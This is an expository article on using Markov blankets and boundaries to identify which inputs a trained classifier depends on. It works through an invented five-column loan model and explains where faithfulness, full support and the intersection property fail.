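# Using Markov Blankets to Find Which Inputs a Trained Classifier Depends On, and Where the Faithfulness Assumption Fails

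## The classifier, conditional independence and the Markov blanket

A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables whose values, once known, make all the remaining variables uninformative about it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), as part of his work on graphs that represent probabilities. Researchers have since written many algorithms that estimate a Markov blanket from data. They mostly apply these algorithms to real-world variables, such as a diagnosis or a price, but the target can also be the output of a trained classifier. The hope is then that the algorithm will return the inputs on which the output depends.

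Here, a classifier is a fixed function f that takes inputs X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) and returns a prediction Ŷ = f(X). The label Y is the true class, which the classifier's developers trained it to predict. An auditor has a table of inputs and predictions, with one row per case, and wants the shortest list of inputs that accounts for Ŷ. The auditor may not be able to find this list by reading f, because its owner may keep it secret or it may have so many parameters that reading them would reveal little.

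The target variable of the audit is the prediction Ŷ throughout. It is easily confused with the label Y, which is the subject of most of the literature on Markov blankets. In lending, Y might be whether an applicant would repay. If home owners repay more reliably than tenants on the same income, home ownership helps to predict Y, but a particular lender's model may not use it. A badly trained model can also depend on a column that has no bearing on repayment.

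### A loan model with five inputs

A small invented lender makes the definitions concrete. Its table has five columns, each taking the value 1 or 0.

| Column | Meaning of the value 1 | Behaviour in the data |
|---|---|---|
| A | high income | a fair coin |
| B | no recent default | a fair coin, independent of A |
| C | owns a home | agrees with A 90% of the time |
| D | no recent default, according to a second credit bureau | an exact copy of B |
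| E | heads on an unrelated coin flip | a fair coin, independent of everything else |

The model approves a loan (Ŷ = 1) when A = 1 and B = 1, and declines it otherwise. The auditor does not know this rule and has only the records. In 1,000 applications whose frequencies match the probabilities exactly, income and home ownership relate to the decisions as follows.

| Income | Home | Applicants | Approved | Declined |
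|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | C = 1 | 450 | 225 | 225 |
| A = 1 | C = 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A = 0 | C = 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A = 0 | C = 0 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

The model approves 250 of the 1,000, a probability of 0.25. It approves 225 of the 500 home owners, or 0.45, and 25 of the 500 others, or 0.05. Home owners are therefore nine times as likely to be approved in this data, but the rule does not use home ownership. The difference comes entirely from income. A home owner has a high income with probability 0.9 and a clean record with probability 0.5, so the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For everyone else it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

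The gap between home owners and others disappears when the auditor compares applicants with the same income. Among high-income applicants, half of the home owners get a loan (225 of 450), and so do half of the others (25 of 50). No low-income applicant gets one. Once the auditor knows income (A), home ownership (C) gives no further information about who gets a loan.

### Conditional independence

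The standard name for this pattern is conditional independence. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, define it for any three separate sets of variables. For the audit, take an input Xᵢ, the prediction Ŷ and a set Z of other inputs. Then Xᵢ and Ŷ are conditionally independent given Z when

P(xᵢ, ŷ | z) = P(xᵢ | z) · P(ŷ | z)

for all values xᵢ and ŷ, and for every z that has a positive probability. The usual shorthand is Ŷ ⊥ Xᵢ | Z. The loan table passes the test for C given A. Among the 500 applicants with a high income, 225 both own a home and get a loan, which is 0.45. The share who own a home is 0.9 and the share who get a loan is 0.5, and the product is again 0.45. The other combinations work out in the same way.

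Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, write the condition in a form closer to what an auditor would ask. Applied to the prediction, it is P(ŷ | xᵢ, z) = P(ŷ | z), which means that if the auditor already knows Z, learning Xᵢ does not change the probabilities of the prediction.

The equation in the definition must hold for every value of Z that has positive probability, so a single exception among those values makes the variables dependent given Z. For example, when A = 0 the model declines everyone regardless of B, but when A = 1 the decision depends only on B. Ŷ therefore depends on B given A. The restriction to positive probability also matters. No applicant has B = 1 and D = 0, because D is a copy of B, so no statement of conditional independence covers what the model would do with such an applicant.

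Extra knowledge can also create a dependence where there was none. A and B are independent in the whole population but dependent given Ŷ. Of the 750 declined applicants, 250 have a high income and a recent default, 250 have a low income and a clean record, and 250 have a low income and a recent default. A third of the declined applicants therefore have a high income. Among those with a clean record, none do, because an applicant with both a high income and a clean record would have got the loan. Among those with a recent default, half do.

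### Graphs, separation and faithfulness

Even six variables generate a long list of independence statements, and a directed acyclic graph is a compact way of storing them. Each variable is a node, arrows join some of the nodes, and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. If an arrow runs from A to C, then A is a parent of C and C is a child of A. The descendants of a node are its children, their children and so on. The loan data fit this graph, in which E has no arrows at all:

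C ← A → Ŷ ← B → D      E

The arrows into Ŷ follow the computation. The direction of the arrow from A to C is closer to a convention, because C → A would fit the records just as well. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010) make the general point in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* that observational data alone cannot distinguish X → Y from X ← Y.

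The Markov condition connects a graph to a probability distribution by requiring every variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. C, D and E therefore provide no further information about Ŷ once A and B are known, and no other variable provides further information about C once A is known.

Other independences follow from these, and in a large graph they are hard to spot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geiger in 1987 and Verma and Pearl in 1988 developed a purely graphical test for them. Its name is d-separation. A path is any chain of arrows between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point, and a collider is a node on the path where two arrows meet head to head. A set Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

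- Z contains a node on the path that is not a collider.
- The path has a collider, and Z contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants.

Z separates two nodes when it blocks every path between them.

In the loan graph, the only path from C to Ŷ runs through A, which is not a collider, so conditioning on A separates them. The only path from C to D runs through A, Ŷ and B, and Ŷ is a collider on it. When nothing is known, Ŷ blocks this path, so home ownership and the second bureau's record are independent. Once the auditor knows the decision, the path opens, for the same reason that A and B became dependent among the declined applicants. Knowing a descendant of the collider also opens the path. For example, if the bank sent a letter after every refusal, knowing about the letter would have the same effect as knowing Ŷ.

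Pearl and colleagues report two theorems about this test. First, under the Markov condition, every separation in the graph is an independence in the distribution. Second, no test that uses only the graph can establish more independences, because wherever the graph leaves two variables connected, at least one distribution that satisfies the same Markov condition makes them dependent.

A dependence that holds in at least one distribution compatible with the graph may not hold in all of them, so the distribution that produced the auditor's data may contain independences that the graph does not show. Faithfulness is the assumption that it contains none. Under the Markov condition, separation in the graph implies independence in the distribution, and faithfulness is the converse. Pearl and colleagues use the term "perfect map" for a graph that satisfies both conditions, and they note that many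 distributions have no perfect map.

An analyst can always satisfy the Markov condition by building the graph with a procedure from Pearl and colleagues. The analyst puts the variables in any order, then draws arrows into each one from a minimal set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. No such procedure guarantees faithfulness, and the wrong order alone can produce a graph that violates it.

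With D and E left out and the other variables taken in the order A, B, C, Ŷ, the procedure returns C ← A → Ŷ ← B, which is faithful. The order C, Ŷ, A, B gives a different graph. Ŷ depends on C (0.45 against 0.05), so C gets an arrow to Ŷ. A depends on both C and Ŷ and gets an arrow from each. B depends on Ŷ and A, and C adds no information about B once those two are known, so B gets arrows from Ŷ and A only. This graph satisfies the Markov condition but is unfaithful, because it has a direct arrow from C to Ŷ, which no set of variables can block, even though C and Ŷ are independent given A in the data. Anyone who read the graph as a picture of the model would think that home ownership directly affects the decision.

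### Markov blankets and Markov boundaries

A formal definition of the blanket now takes one line. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, state it as follows, here with Ŷ as the target. Let V be the set of all variables. A set M that does not include Ŷ is a Markov blanket of Ŷ if

Ŷ ⊥ V \ (M ∪ {Ŷ}) | M,

where the backslash means "without". A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket with no proper subset that is also a Markov blanket. In other words, nothing can come out of it.

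In the loan data, {A, B} is a Markov blanket of Ŷ, and so are {A, B, C} and the full set of five inputs. The full set is always a blanket because it leaves out no input that could be informative, so finding a blanket may not narrow down the inputs at all. An auditor needs a Markov boundary, which is a blanket from which no input can be removed. {A, B} is a boundary. Without B, the probability of approval for someone with a high income is 0.5, and learning B moves it to 0 or 1. Without A, the same is true for someone with a clean record. Because D is an exact copy of B, {A, D} is also a boundary. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) points out that only some distributions, including the faithful ones, are guaranteed to have a single boundary.

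Usage of "Markov blanket" and "Markov boundary" varies. Aliferis and colleagues define "Markov blanket" as the minimal set and note that Pearl called it the "boundary". Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, define the two separately but then follow the common habit of calling both "blankets". In an audit, a blanket that isn't minimal lists enough inputs but includes superfluous ones.

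Pearl and colleagues show that in any graph that satisfies the Markov condition, a variable's parents, its children and the children's other parents together form a Markov blanket of that variable, so a blanket can be read directly from the graph. The other parents are included because of colliders. If A is the target, its children are C and Ŷ, and B is the other parent of Ŷ. Among declined home owners, 225 of 275 (about 82%) have a high income. Learning B changes that figure to zero if the record is clean and to 90% if it is not. Knowing Ŷ has made B informative about A, so a blanket of A that includes Ŷ must also include B or its copy.

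None of the five inputs is a child of Ŷ in the loan graph, so the recipe correctly returns only its parents, A and B. In the unfaithful graph, Ŷ has C as a parent and A and B as children, so the recipe returns {A, B, C}. This set is a valid blanket but not a boundary, and Pearl and colleagues warn that blankets read from a graph are in general not minimal. Lee and colleagues explain that under the Markov condition, the boundary in the distribution lies inside the boundary in the graph, and that constraint-based methods, which test independences one after another, commonly assume faithfulness to make the two equal. Liu and Liu state the usual result that if the graph is faithful, a variable's parents, children and children's other parents form its unique Markov boundary.

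Learning Markov blankets from data grew out of two fields: Bayesian networks, which are graphs of the kind above together with their probabilities, and feature selection, the choice of which columns a predictive model should use. Koller and Sahami (1996) introduced Markov blankets to feature selection in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*. In *Towards Principled Feature Selection*, Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003) connected the two fields by relating an existing definition of a relevant feature to the target's Markov blanket in a faithful network.

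Markov blankets are still used mainly for feature selection, where some mistakes are acceptable that would not be in an audit. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks with known boundaries and compared models given only the boundary with models given every column. The median reduction in error from using only the boundary ranged from 2% for the LASSO, a regression method that discards columns on its own, to 35% for ridge regression, which keeps them all. But the exact boundary was only one of many sets of columns that beat the full table, and leaving out a true member reduced accuracy more than adding a redundant one. {A, B, C} is therefore a good answer for forecasting from the lender's data, since one redundant column does little harm, but in an audit of the lender's model it would falsely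 indicate that the model takes home ownership into account.

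## What it means for a prediction to depend on an input

An auditor who reports that a lender's model "depends on home ownership" could mean that changing home ownership would change some decision, that home ownership helps to predict the decisions in the records, or that it helps to predict repayment. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort methods for rating inputs by what each method counts as irrelevance, and conclude that analysts should not swap one method for another unless both use the same definition of irrelevance.

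### Functional and statistical dependence

A model depends functionally on an input if changing that input alone changes the output for at least one setting of the others. Raskutti and colleagues measure this by the largest change that the input can make:

Rᵢ = sup |f(x) − f(x′)|, over all x and x′ that differ only in input i.

If Rᵢ = 0, the function never uses the input. The definition does not involve probabilities. In the loan model, R is 1 for income (A) and the first bureau's record (B), and 0 for home ownership (C), the second bureau's record (D) and the coin flip (E). R is 1 if the input affects the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. For example, income makes no difference for an applicant with a recent default, but it decides the outcome for an applicant with a clean record.

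The definition also covers inputs that never occur. Because D is a copy of B, changing B alone produces an applicant whose two credit records disagree, and the lender has no such applicants. An auditor who has only the lender's records therefore cannot tell whether the model uses B or D.

Statistical dependence is a property of the model and the population together, and it can be marginal or conditional. An input is marginally dependent on the prediction if it is informative about the prediction when nothing else is known. It is conditionally dependent if it is still informative once all the other inputs are known. Home ownership is marginally dependent on the prediction but not conditionally dependent.

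The prediction does not conditionally depend on B either, even though the model uses B, because D determines B. The same is true of D, because B determines D. Income is the only input of the five that passes the conditional test, but income alone is not a Markov blanket. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, define a blanket by running this test on each input in turn. They assume that no input is an exact function of the others so that the definition works.

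The choice of notion matters in fairness audits. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires the prediction to be independent of a protected attribute. Raskutti and colleagues classify it as a condition on marginal dependence. If home ownership were a protected attribute, the loan model would fail demographic parity even though it doesn't use home ownership.

### The label's boundary and the model's inputs

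The label Y, whether an applicant would repay, has its own Markov boundary. Suppose that applicants repay with these probabilities, which are invented like the rest of the example:

| Applicants | Home owners | Others |
|---|---|---|
| High income and clean record | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Everyone else | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Home ownership (C) is informative about repayment even when the other inputs are known, so the label's boundary is {A, B, C}, or {A, C, D} with the copy in place of the original. The lender's model does not use C, even though C is in the boundary, and it is still the best possible classifier for this label. A classifier makes the fewest errors by predicting repayment whenever repayment has a probability above 0.5. This is true of exactly the applicants with a high income and a clean record, and they are the ones the lender's rule selects.

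A model can also use an input from outside the label's boundary. Suppose a faulty version of the model approves an applicant only if A, B and E are all 1. The coin flip, E, has no bearing on repayment, but it causes the faulty model to refuse half of the applicants the original model would have approved. A blanket algorithm with Y as its target would return the same inputs for both models, because the repayment data are the same.

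The five inputs of the original model now compare as follows.

| Input | Changing it alone can change the decision | Informative about the decision on its own | Informative about the decision given the other four | Informative about repayment given the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, income | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B, first bureau | yes | yes | no | no |
| C, home | no | yes | no | yes |
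| D, second bureau | no | yes | no | no |
| E, coin flip | no | no | no | no |

The auditor also has to choose whether to audit the model's score or its class. If the lender's system outputs the probability of repayment, home ownership raises the score from 0.91 to 0.93 for a strong applicant and from 0.40 to 0.42 for anyone else. Neither change crosses the threshold of 0.5, so the class stays the same. The boundary of the score is therefore {A, B, C}, while that of the class is {A, B}. An audit of the class would correctly omit home ownership, but its result would no longer hold if the lender raised the threshold to 0.92, because only strong applicants who own homes would then get a loan.

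Reyero Lobo and colleagues study when an ideal predictor uses exactly the inputs that the label depends on. They prove that this holds for a numerical label that equals a function of the inputs plus independent noise. It also holds for a two-class label if the predictor outputs a score that determines the class probability. They also repeat a counterexample in which the label follows a normal distribution with mean X₁ and variance X₂. A perfect predictor of the mean does not use X₂, although the label depends on it.

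The label's Markov boundary can differ from the set of its causes and effects. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) consider models that use recordings of brain activity to infer which stimulus a person received. If the stimulus S and a signal X₂ both affect another signal X₁, then X₂ helps identify S because it accounts for part of X₁, even though X₂ is not an effect of S. If S affects X₂ only through X₁, then X₂ is an effect of S but adds no information about S once X₁ is known.

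### A recourse method that relies on the label's blanket

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, assume that the model's inputs match the label's Markov blanket. They call this assumption "aligned model" and describe it as the idea that an ideal model would learn only from the blanket features. Their method for recourse (advice on what a person could change to get a different decision) learns the blanket from training data, then requests further information from inside it from an applicant, at the lowest cost it can.

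Their proofs require the model's output to stay the same when features outside the blanket change. Two of their results follow directly from this, that fixing the blanket's values fixes the prediction and that changing anything else never changes it. Their theorem lists only the Markov condition and faithfulness as assumptions, but the proofs of both results also use the aligned model.

Both results fail for the faulty loan model. The coin flip determines whether an applicant with A, B and C all equal to 1 gets a loan. The method would classify the coin flip as irrelevant, so a strong applicant whom the model had turned down would get no useful advice.

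Even with an aligned model, a feature in the blanket may never change the predicted class. Galwaduge and Samarabandu therefore add a "label flipping condition", which requires that some plausible change in the feature alter the most probable class. Home ownership fails this condition in the loan example. They also report a real case from a dataset on borrowers in financial distress, where the blanket had three of the ten features and their method found too few recourse options to average. They say this is because none of the three features could flip the prediction.

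Their experiments also give some reason to doubt the aligned-model assumption. Three other methods, which may request any feature, found more recourse options than theirs did. Galwaduge and Samarabandu attribute the difference to features outside the blanket, which they consider irrelevant to the decision. But if changing a feature flips a trained model's output, that model depends on the feature. So if their attribution is right, models that learn from a wider set of features do not satisfy the assumption, and auditors usually encounter such models.

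### What is enough to fix one decision

Local sufficiency concerns a single case. A set of input values is sufficient for a decision if it fixes that decision whatever the other inputs are. Only A = 1 and B = 1 together are sufficient for an approval. For an applicant with a low income (A = 0) and a clean record (B = 1), the low income is sufficient for a refusal. For an applicant with a low income (A = 0) and a recent default (B = 0), either one is sufficient. An explanation of one refusal may therefore mention only income, even though the model also uses credit records.

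Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced an early method for finding such sets, which they called sufficient input subsets. The method applies when a model's score for a decision is at least some threshold τ. It keeps the values of a few features, replaces every other feature with its average in the data, and checks whether the score still reaches τ. The goal is a collection of separate subsets that meets three conditions:

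- Each subset is enough on its own.
- No smaller part of a subset is enough.
- The score falls below τ when averages replace all the subsets at once.

Checking every combination would take too long, so the search is approximate. It starts from the full input and repeatedly masks the feature whose removal lowers the score least. It then restores features in reverse order until the score reaches τ again. The restored features form the first subset, and the search starts again without them.

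Applying this to the loan model requires a score that is defined for averages as well as for 0 and 1. The smaller of A and B works as an approval score because it matches the lender's rule whenever both are 0 or 1. A and B each have an average of 0.5. With τ = 0.7, the method returns {A, B} for an approved applicant. For a refusal, the score is 1 minus the smaller value, and the method returns two subsets, {A} and {B}, for an applicant with a low income and a recent default.

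The replacement values affect the answer. If masked inputs were set to zero instead of their averages, a fully masked applicant would have a low income and a recent default, and the model would refuse the loan. Carter and colleagues note that their method returns no subset for a decision that the model reaches even on a fully masked input, so with zeros it would return no subset for any refusal.

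Carter and colleagues also used the method to compare two networks that recognise handwritten digits with similar accuracy. The pixel subsets found for one network were usually not enough for the other to reach the same decision. For the digit 4, the convolutional network relied mainly on connected strokes in a small part of the image, while the other relied mainly on pixels spread across the digit. Both networks had learned from the same labels, so analysing the labels could not have revealed this difference.

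Replacing the other features with averages tests only one alternative input. Newer methods use software that proves properties of neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how such software can certify that a subset is sufficient. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the guarantee covers every input within a chosen distance of the original. That paper also distinguishes between a sufficient subset that no feature can be removed from and one with the fewest possible features. If a model approved anyone with C = 1 and anyone with A = B = 1, then {A, B} and {C} would both be sufficient for an applicant with all three. Neither would stay sufficient if a feature were removed, but {C} is smaller. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scales such proofs to larger networks and gives smaller explanations than an earlier tool,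 VERIX+.

### Actual causes of a prediction

Changing one input while holding the rest fixed can describe a person who could not exist. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, avoid this by adding a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each input from other inputs and background factors. They then search for actual causes, as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define them. A set of input values is an actual cause of a prediction if:

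- The values and the prediction both occurred.
- Changing the values would change the prediction, possibly while some other inputs stay at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

In their loan example, a network gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank counts 0.5 or more as high. High expenses are one actual cause, because without them the risk falls to 0.41. Negative cashflow is another, but only if the applicant's lack of unsecured exposure stays fixed. Otherwise, under the equations for this applicant, removing the negative cashflow introduces unsecured exposure, and the risk stays high.

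Strobel and colleagues tested how much the equations matter by generating random causal graphs with 6 to 34 variables, linked by AND and OR rules. They trained a network on inputs from each graph. Their algorithm then searched for all minimal causes twice, once with the true equations and once with every link between inputs removed. Both searches finished on 111 of 135 instances.

The search that treated inputs as independent found 59% more causes but only 33% of the true minimal ones. Strobel and colleagues checked the causes it found against the true equations. Of these, 20.7% matched a true cause exactly, 74.3% would change the prediction but included more inputs than necessary, and 5.0% were spurious. Under the true equations, changing one input also changes the inputs that depend on it, so a smaller set can have the same effect.

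They found a higher rate of spurious causes in a case study of a US food-assistance programme. They took the equations from federal eligibility rules. A network flagged households whose benefits might contain errors. Treating its 20 inputs as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious. The sample had only 11 distinct household profiles.

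These results assume that the causal model is correct, and finding the actual causes of a prediction is different from checking which inputs the function uses. The records in the first loan example are equally consistent with income affecting home ownership and with home ownership affecting income. If home ownership affected income, taking away an approved applicant's home could lower their income and lead to a refusal. Home ownership would then be an actual cause of the approval, even though the classifier does not use it.

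### Conditional predictive impact

Conditional predictive impact (CPI) measures how much a model's error grows when a random stand-in replaces an input or a group of inputs. The stand-in has the same relationship to the remaining inputs as the original but carries no further information about the target. If x̃ is the row with the stand-in, t is the target and L is the loss, a measure of error, then

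CPI = E[L(f(x̃), t) − L(f(x), t)].

The auditor does not retrain the model. Suppose the target is the loan model's own decision and the loss is 1 for each decision that changes. The auditor replaces income with a newly drawn value that agrees with home ownership 90% of the time. The old and new values differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. This difference changes the decision only for the half of applicants with a clean record, so the CPI of income is 0.18 / 2 = 0.09.

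The CPI of B is zero because D is a copy of B, so any replacement value consistent with D equals B. If the auditor replaces B and D together, the new record differs from the old one half of the time and matters for the half of applicants with a high income, which gives 0.25. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) makes the general point that CPI can give little or no importance to an input that shares its information with others. This is reasonable for choosing a small set of features, but it can mislead an auditor who wants to know what a model uses.

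Shuffling B without regard to D would also give B a value of 0.25, but only by running the model on applicants whose credit records disagree. *xplainfi* (2026) describes software for several such measures and points out that each measures reliance under a particular way of replacing inputs. These measures are therefore not interchangeable with general measures of statistical dependence.

In practice the auditor has to estimate the distribution from which to draw the stand-ins. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proves that the estimated CPI of an irrelevant input approaches zero as the amount of data grows, if either the stand-ins or the fitted model is accurate. For an input that the model does not use, such as C, the estimate is exactly zero with any stand-in, because replacing the input never changes the output.

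CPI usually measures error against the label, so it can miss inputs that a model uses. In the faulty loan model, replacing the coin flip E with a new one changes the decision for half of the applicants with a high income and a clean record, so E's CPI is 0.125 when error is measured against the model's own decisions. E's CPI is zero when error is measured against repayment, because the new coin flip predicts repayment no worse than the old one.

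## When the Markov boundary is the set of inputs the model uses

An auditor who has only records can measure statistical dependence, but usually wants to know about functional dependence. For a prediction the two can coincide, because a model computes its output last and from its inputs alone. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (Chen and Bhatia, 2024) builds on this by representing a model as a "predictive graph", in which the prediction never causes an input and no hidden factor affects both an input and the prediction. The inputs may be related to one another in any way.

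In one example, a model predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. A conventional graph of these four variables would imply that changing the prescription has no effect on the symptom. But the prescription is an input to the model, so editing it can change the predicted symptom.

A node's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. A prediction with no children therefore has only its parents in its blanket, and these are the inputs that f uses. For this to hold, the table must include every input to the model and no column filled in after the decision. If the lender's table lacked income, for example, home ownership would enter the boundary as a proxy for it.

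The graph alone does not show that the parents are a boundary, because a blanket read from an unfaithful graph may include unnecessary variables. Arguing from the function itself avoids this problem.

### The proof

Let U be the set of inputs that f uses, meaning those with Rᵢ > 0. If the inputs have full support, meaning every combination of their possible values has positive probability, then U is the only Markov boundary of Ŷ. The proof has four steps.

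1. **U is a blanket.** Changing inputs outside U never changes the output. The values of U therefore fix Ŷ, and no other input can add information.
2. **Every blanket fixes the prediction.** If S is a blanket, then P(ŷ | x_S) = P(ŷ | x) for every x that occurs. Since Ŷ is an exact function of x, the right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the left-hand side is too. On the data, Ŷ therefore equals some function of S.
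3. **Every blanket contains U.** Suppose a blanket S left out an input i that f uses. By the definition of U, some x and x′ differ only in i and have f(x) ≠ f(x′). Under full support both occur. They have the same values on S, so by step 2 they should get the same prediction, which is a contradiction.
4. **U is the only boundary.** No proper subset of U is a blanket, because every blanket contains U. Any other blanket is larger than U and has something to remove.

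Tran (2026), in *Recovering the Reduct Family and the Core from Random Samples*, reaches the same result through rough-set theory, the study of which columns in a table are needed to determine a decision. A boundary of this kind is called a "reduct", and the inputs that all reducts share form the "core". When every combination of values occurs, there is only one reduct, which is also the core.

The proof uses full support but not faithfulness. Suppose a model approves an applicant when exactly one of two independent fair coins lands heads. Neither coin is informative on its own, which violates faithfulness, but the two coins are still the unique boundary. A search algorithm may miss them if it relies on the composition property, which assumes that variables that are uninformative separately are also uninformative together.

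Step 3 of the proof requires only that, for each input the model uses, the population contains at least one pair of cases that differ in that input alone and get different predictions. This is a weaker condition than full support. The inputs can also be strongly correlated. In the loan data without the copied column D, home ownership agrees with income 90% of the time, but all 16 combinations of A, B, C and E still occur, the rarest with a probability of 1.25%, so the unique boundary is {A, B}.

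The same pairs justify the simple procedure of testing each input given all the others. Chen and Bhatia prove that under full support this procedure finds exactly the inputs that directly affect the prediction. They call it naive because the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 yes/no inputs to hold fixed, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to cover. They propose "weak faithfulness" as an alternative to full support. This is the assumption that the prediction remains dependent on every input the model uses, whatever else the auditor knows.

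### The same theorem for a noisy label

Wan and colleagues prove a similar result, their Theorem 2.2, for a label that is partly random. No set of inputs fixes such a label, so they work with prediction error. Let R*(S) be the smallest average squared error that any predictor can achieve using only the inputs in S. They call S "Bayes sufficient" if R*(S) is as small as it would be with every input. The theorem states that the label's boundary M is Bayes sufficient and that every Bayes-sufficient set contains M. Their proof starts from the identity

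R*(S) = R*(M) + E[(E[Y | X_M] − E[Y | X_S])²].

S is therefore sufficient only if it gives the same expected label as M in every case. Suppose S leaves out a member j of M. The theorem assumes a density that is positive on every combination of values, so j can vary while S stays fixed, and the expected label could not depend on j. This contradicts the theorem's assumption that every member of M changes the expected label. Step 3 above uses the same argument.

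Wan and colleagues also assume faithfulness, but their proof does not use it. The proof relies instead on the assumption that each member of the Markov boundary changes the expected label, and they note that this assumption fails for an input that affects only the noise. An exact prediction has no noise, and any input that f uses changes the prediction for some combination of values. The result for predictions therefore needs fewer assumptions than the one for labels.

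### Two columns with the same information

Full support fails once D, the second bureau's record, is back in the table. The model uses B, but no two applicants differ only in B, so step 3 cannot show that every blanket contains B.

Tran borrows a construction from rough-set theory that finds the boundaries directly. For each pair of cases with different decisions, it lists the inputs on which the two cases differ. A set of inputs determines the decision exactly when it contains at least one input from every list, since otherwise some pair with different decisions would match on every input in the set. In the loan data, an approved applicant and a declined one may differ only in income, which gives the list {A}. Another such pair may differ only in their credit records, which gives {B, D}. Every other list contains all of {A} or all of {B, D}. A boundary therefore consists of A and either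 B or D, which gives {A, B} and {A, D}.

The lists also show what we can infer from the records about the lender's code. Two applicants who differ only in income get different decisions, so the code must read income. Two who differ only in B and D get different decisions, so the code must read at least one of these columns. All five rules below fit every record in the data.

| Rule in the code | Inputs it uses | Decision if A = 1, B = 1 and D = 0 |
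|---|---|---|
| Approve if A = 1 and B = 1 | A, B | approve |
| Approve if A = 1 and D = 1 | A, D | decline |
| Approve if A, B and D are all 1 | A, B, D | decline |
| Approve if A = 1 and at least one of B and D is 1 | A, B, D | approve |
| If B = D, approve if A = 1 and B = 1; otherwise follow the coin flip E | A, B, D, E | depends on E |

The rules differ only for applicants whose credit records disagree, and the data contain no such applicants. Under the last three rules, the set of inputs the code uses is not a Markov boundary, so even a complete list of boundaries would not include it.

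### The intersection property

Testing each input given all the others discards both B and D, and the set that remains, {A}, is not a blanket. The mistake is to infer from "either one can go" that both can go. The intersection property is the condition under which this inference is valid. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, states it for any variables, and for the loan columns it reads:

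if Ŷ ⊥ B | {A, D} and Ŷ ⊥ D | {A, B}, then Ŷ ⊥ {B, D} | A.

Both premises are true of the loan data, but the conclusion is false. Liu and Liu list the standard results that full support guarantees the intersection property, which in turn guarantees a single Markov boundary. They also prove that the intersection property fails exactly when the data contain "information equivalence", where two sets of variables are each informative about a target but each is redundant given the other. B and D are equivalent in this sense once income is known.

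No graph can be faithful to these data, because faithful distributions have the intersection property and these data do not. The graph in the opening section has an arrow from B to Ŷ, although B and Ŷ are independent given A and D. Weak faithfulness fails for the same reason.

The one-at-a-time test returns the core, which is the set of inputs common to all Markov boundaries. This holds even when the target is not an exact function of the inputs, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) illustrates with a distribution that has four boundaries. If every input that a model uses had a copy, the core would be empty and the test would return no inputs.

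Columns can be interchangeable without being copies. Tran gives an example with three binary inputs in which the decision is 1 only if a₁ = 1 and the other two are 0. a₂ and a₃ differ only in some cases where a₁ = 0, when the decision is 0 anyway, so both {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₃} are boundaries.

In a continuous example from Peters, one measurement lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and another equals the first plus noise of at most 0.3. The noise never changes the sign, and the target depends only on the sign and its own noise, so each measurement makes the other redundant. Two imprecise income figures would be interchangeable in the same way if no applicant's income were near the lender's threshold.

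For continuous densities, Peters also proves that the property holds for every possible target if and only if any region of the data can be reached from any other by changing one variable at a time. Each change may jump a gap but must end at values that occur. This condition is weaker than full support, but it guarantees only that the boundary is unique, not that it is the set the code uses. Suppose some applicants had B = 1 and D = 0 but none had B = 0 and D = 1, so that a clean second record implied a clean first one. If the code required both records to be clean, the unique boundary would be {A, D}, although the code also reads B.

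### Derived columns and one-hot codes

Tables often contain columns computed from other columns. Suppose a lender records monthly income, monthly debt payments and the amount left over, and its model approves anyone with more than 500 left over. The amount left over is a boundary by itself. Income and payments together are another, because they determine the amount left over. Any two of the columns determine the third, so the one-at-a-time test discards all three. The shorter boundary is not necessarily the set of inputs the model uses, because the model's code may subtract payments from income.

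Recent explanation methods also have this problem. *MCIR* (2026) presents a feature score that is zero for any feature that exactly duplicates, or is computed from, the features the method holds fixed. The analyst's choice of features to hold fixed determines which column keeps a positive score, so the score cannot distinguish an original from its copy.

One-hot coding produces the same redundancy in almost any table with categories. It replaces a categorical variable such as region with one yes/no column per value, exactly one of which is 1 in each row. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (Bhaduri, Ma and Janson, 2025) studies such columns along with other "compositional" data, whose columns add up to a constant. Each column is a function of the others, so a test of one column given all the rest has no power, whatever the true relationship.

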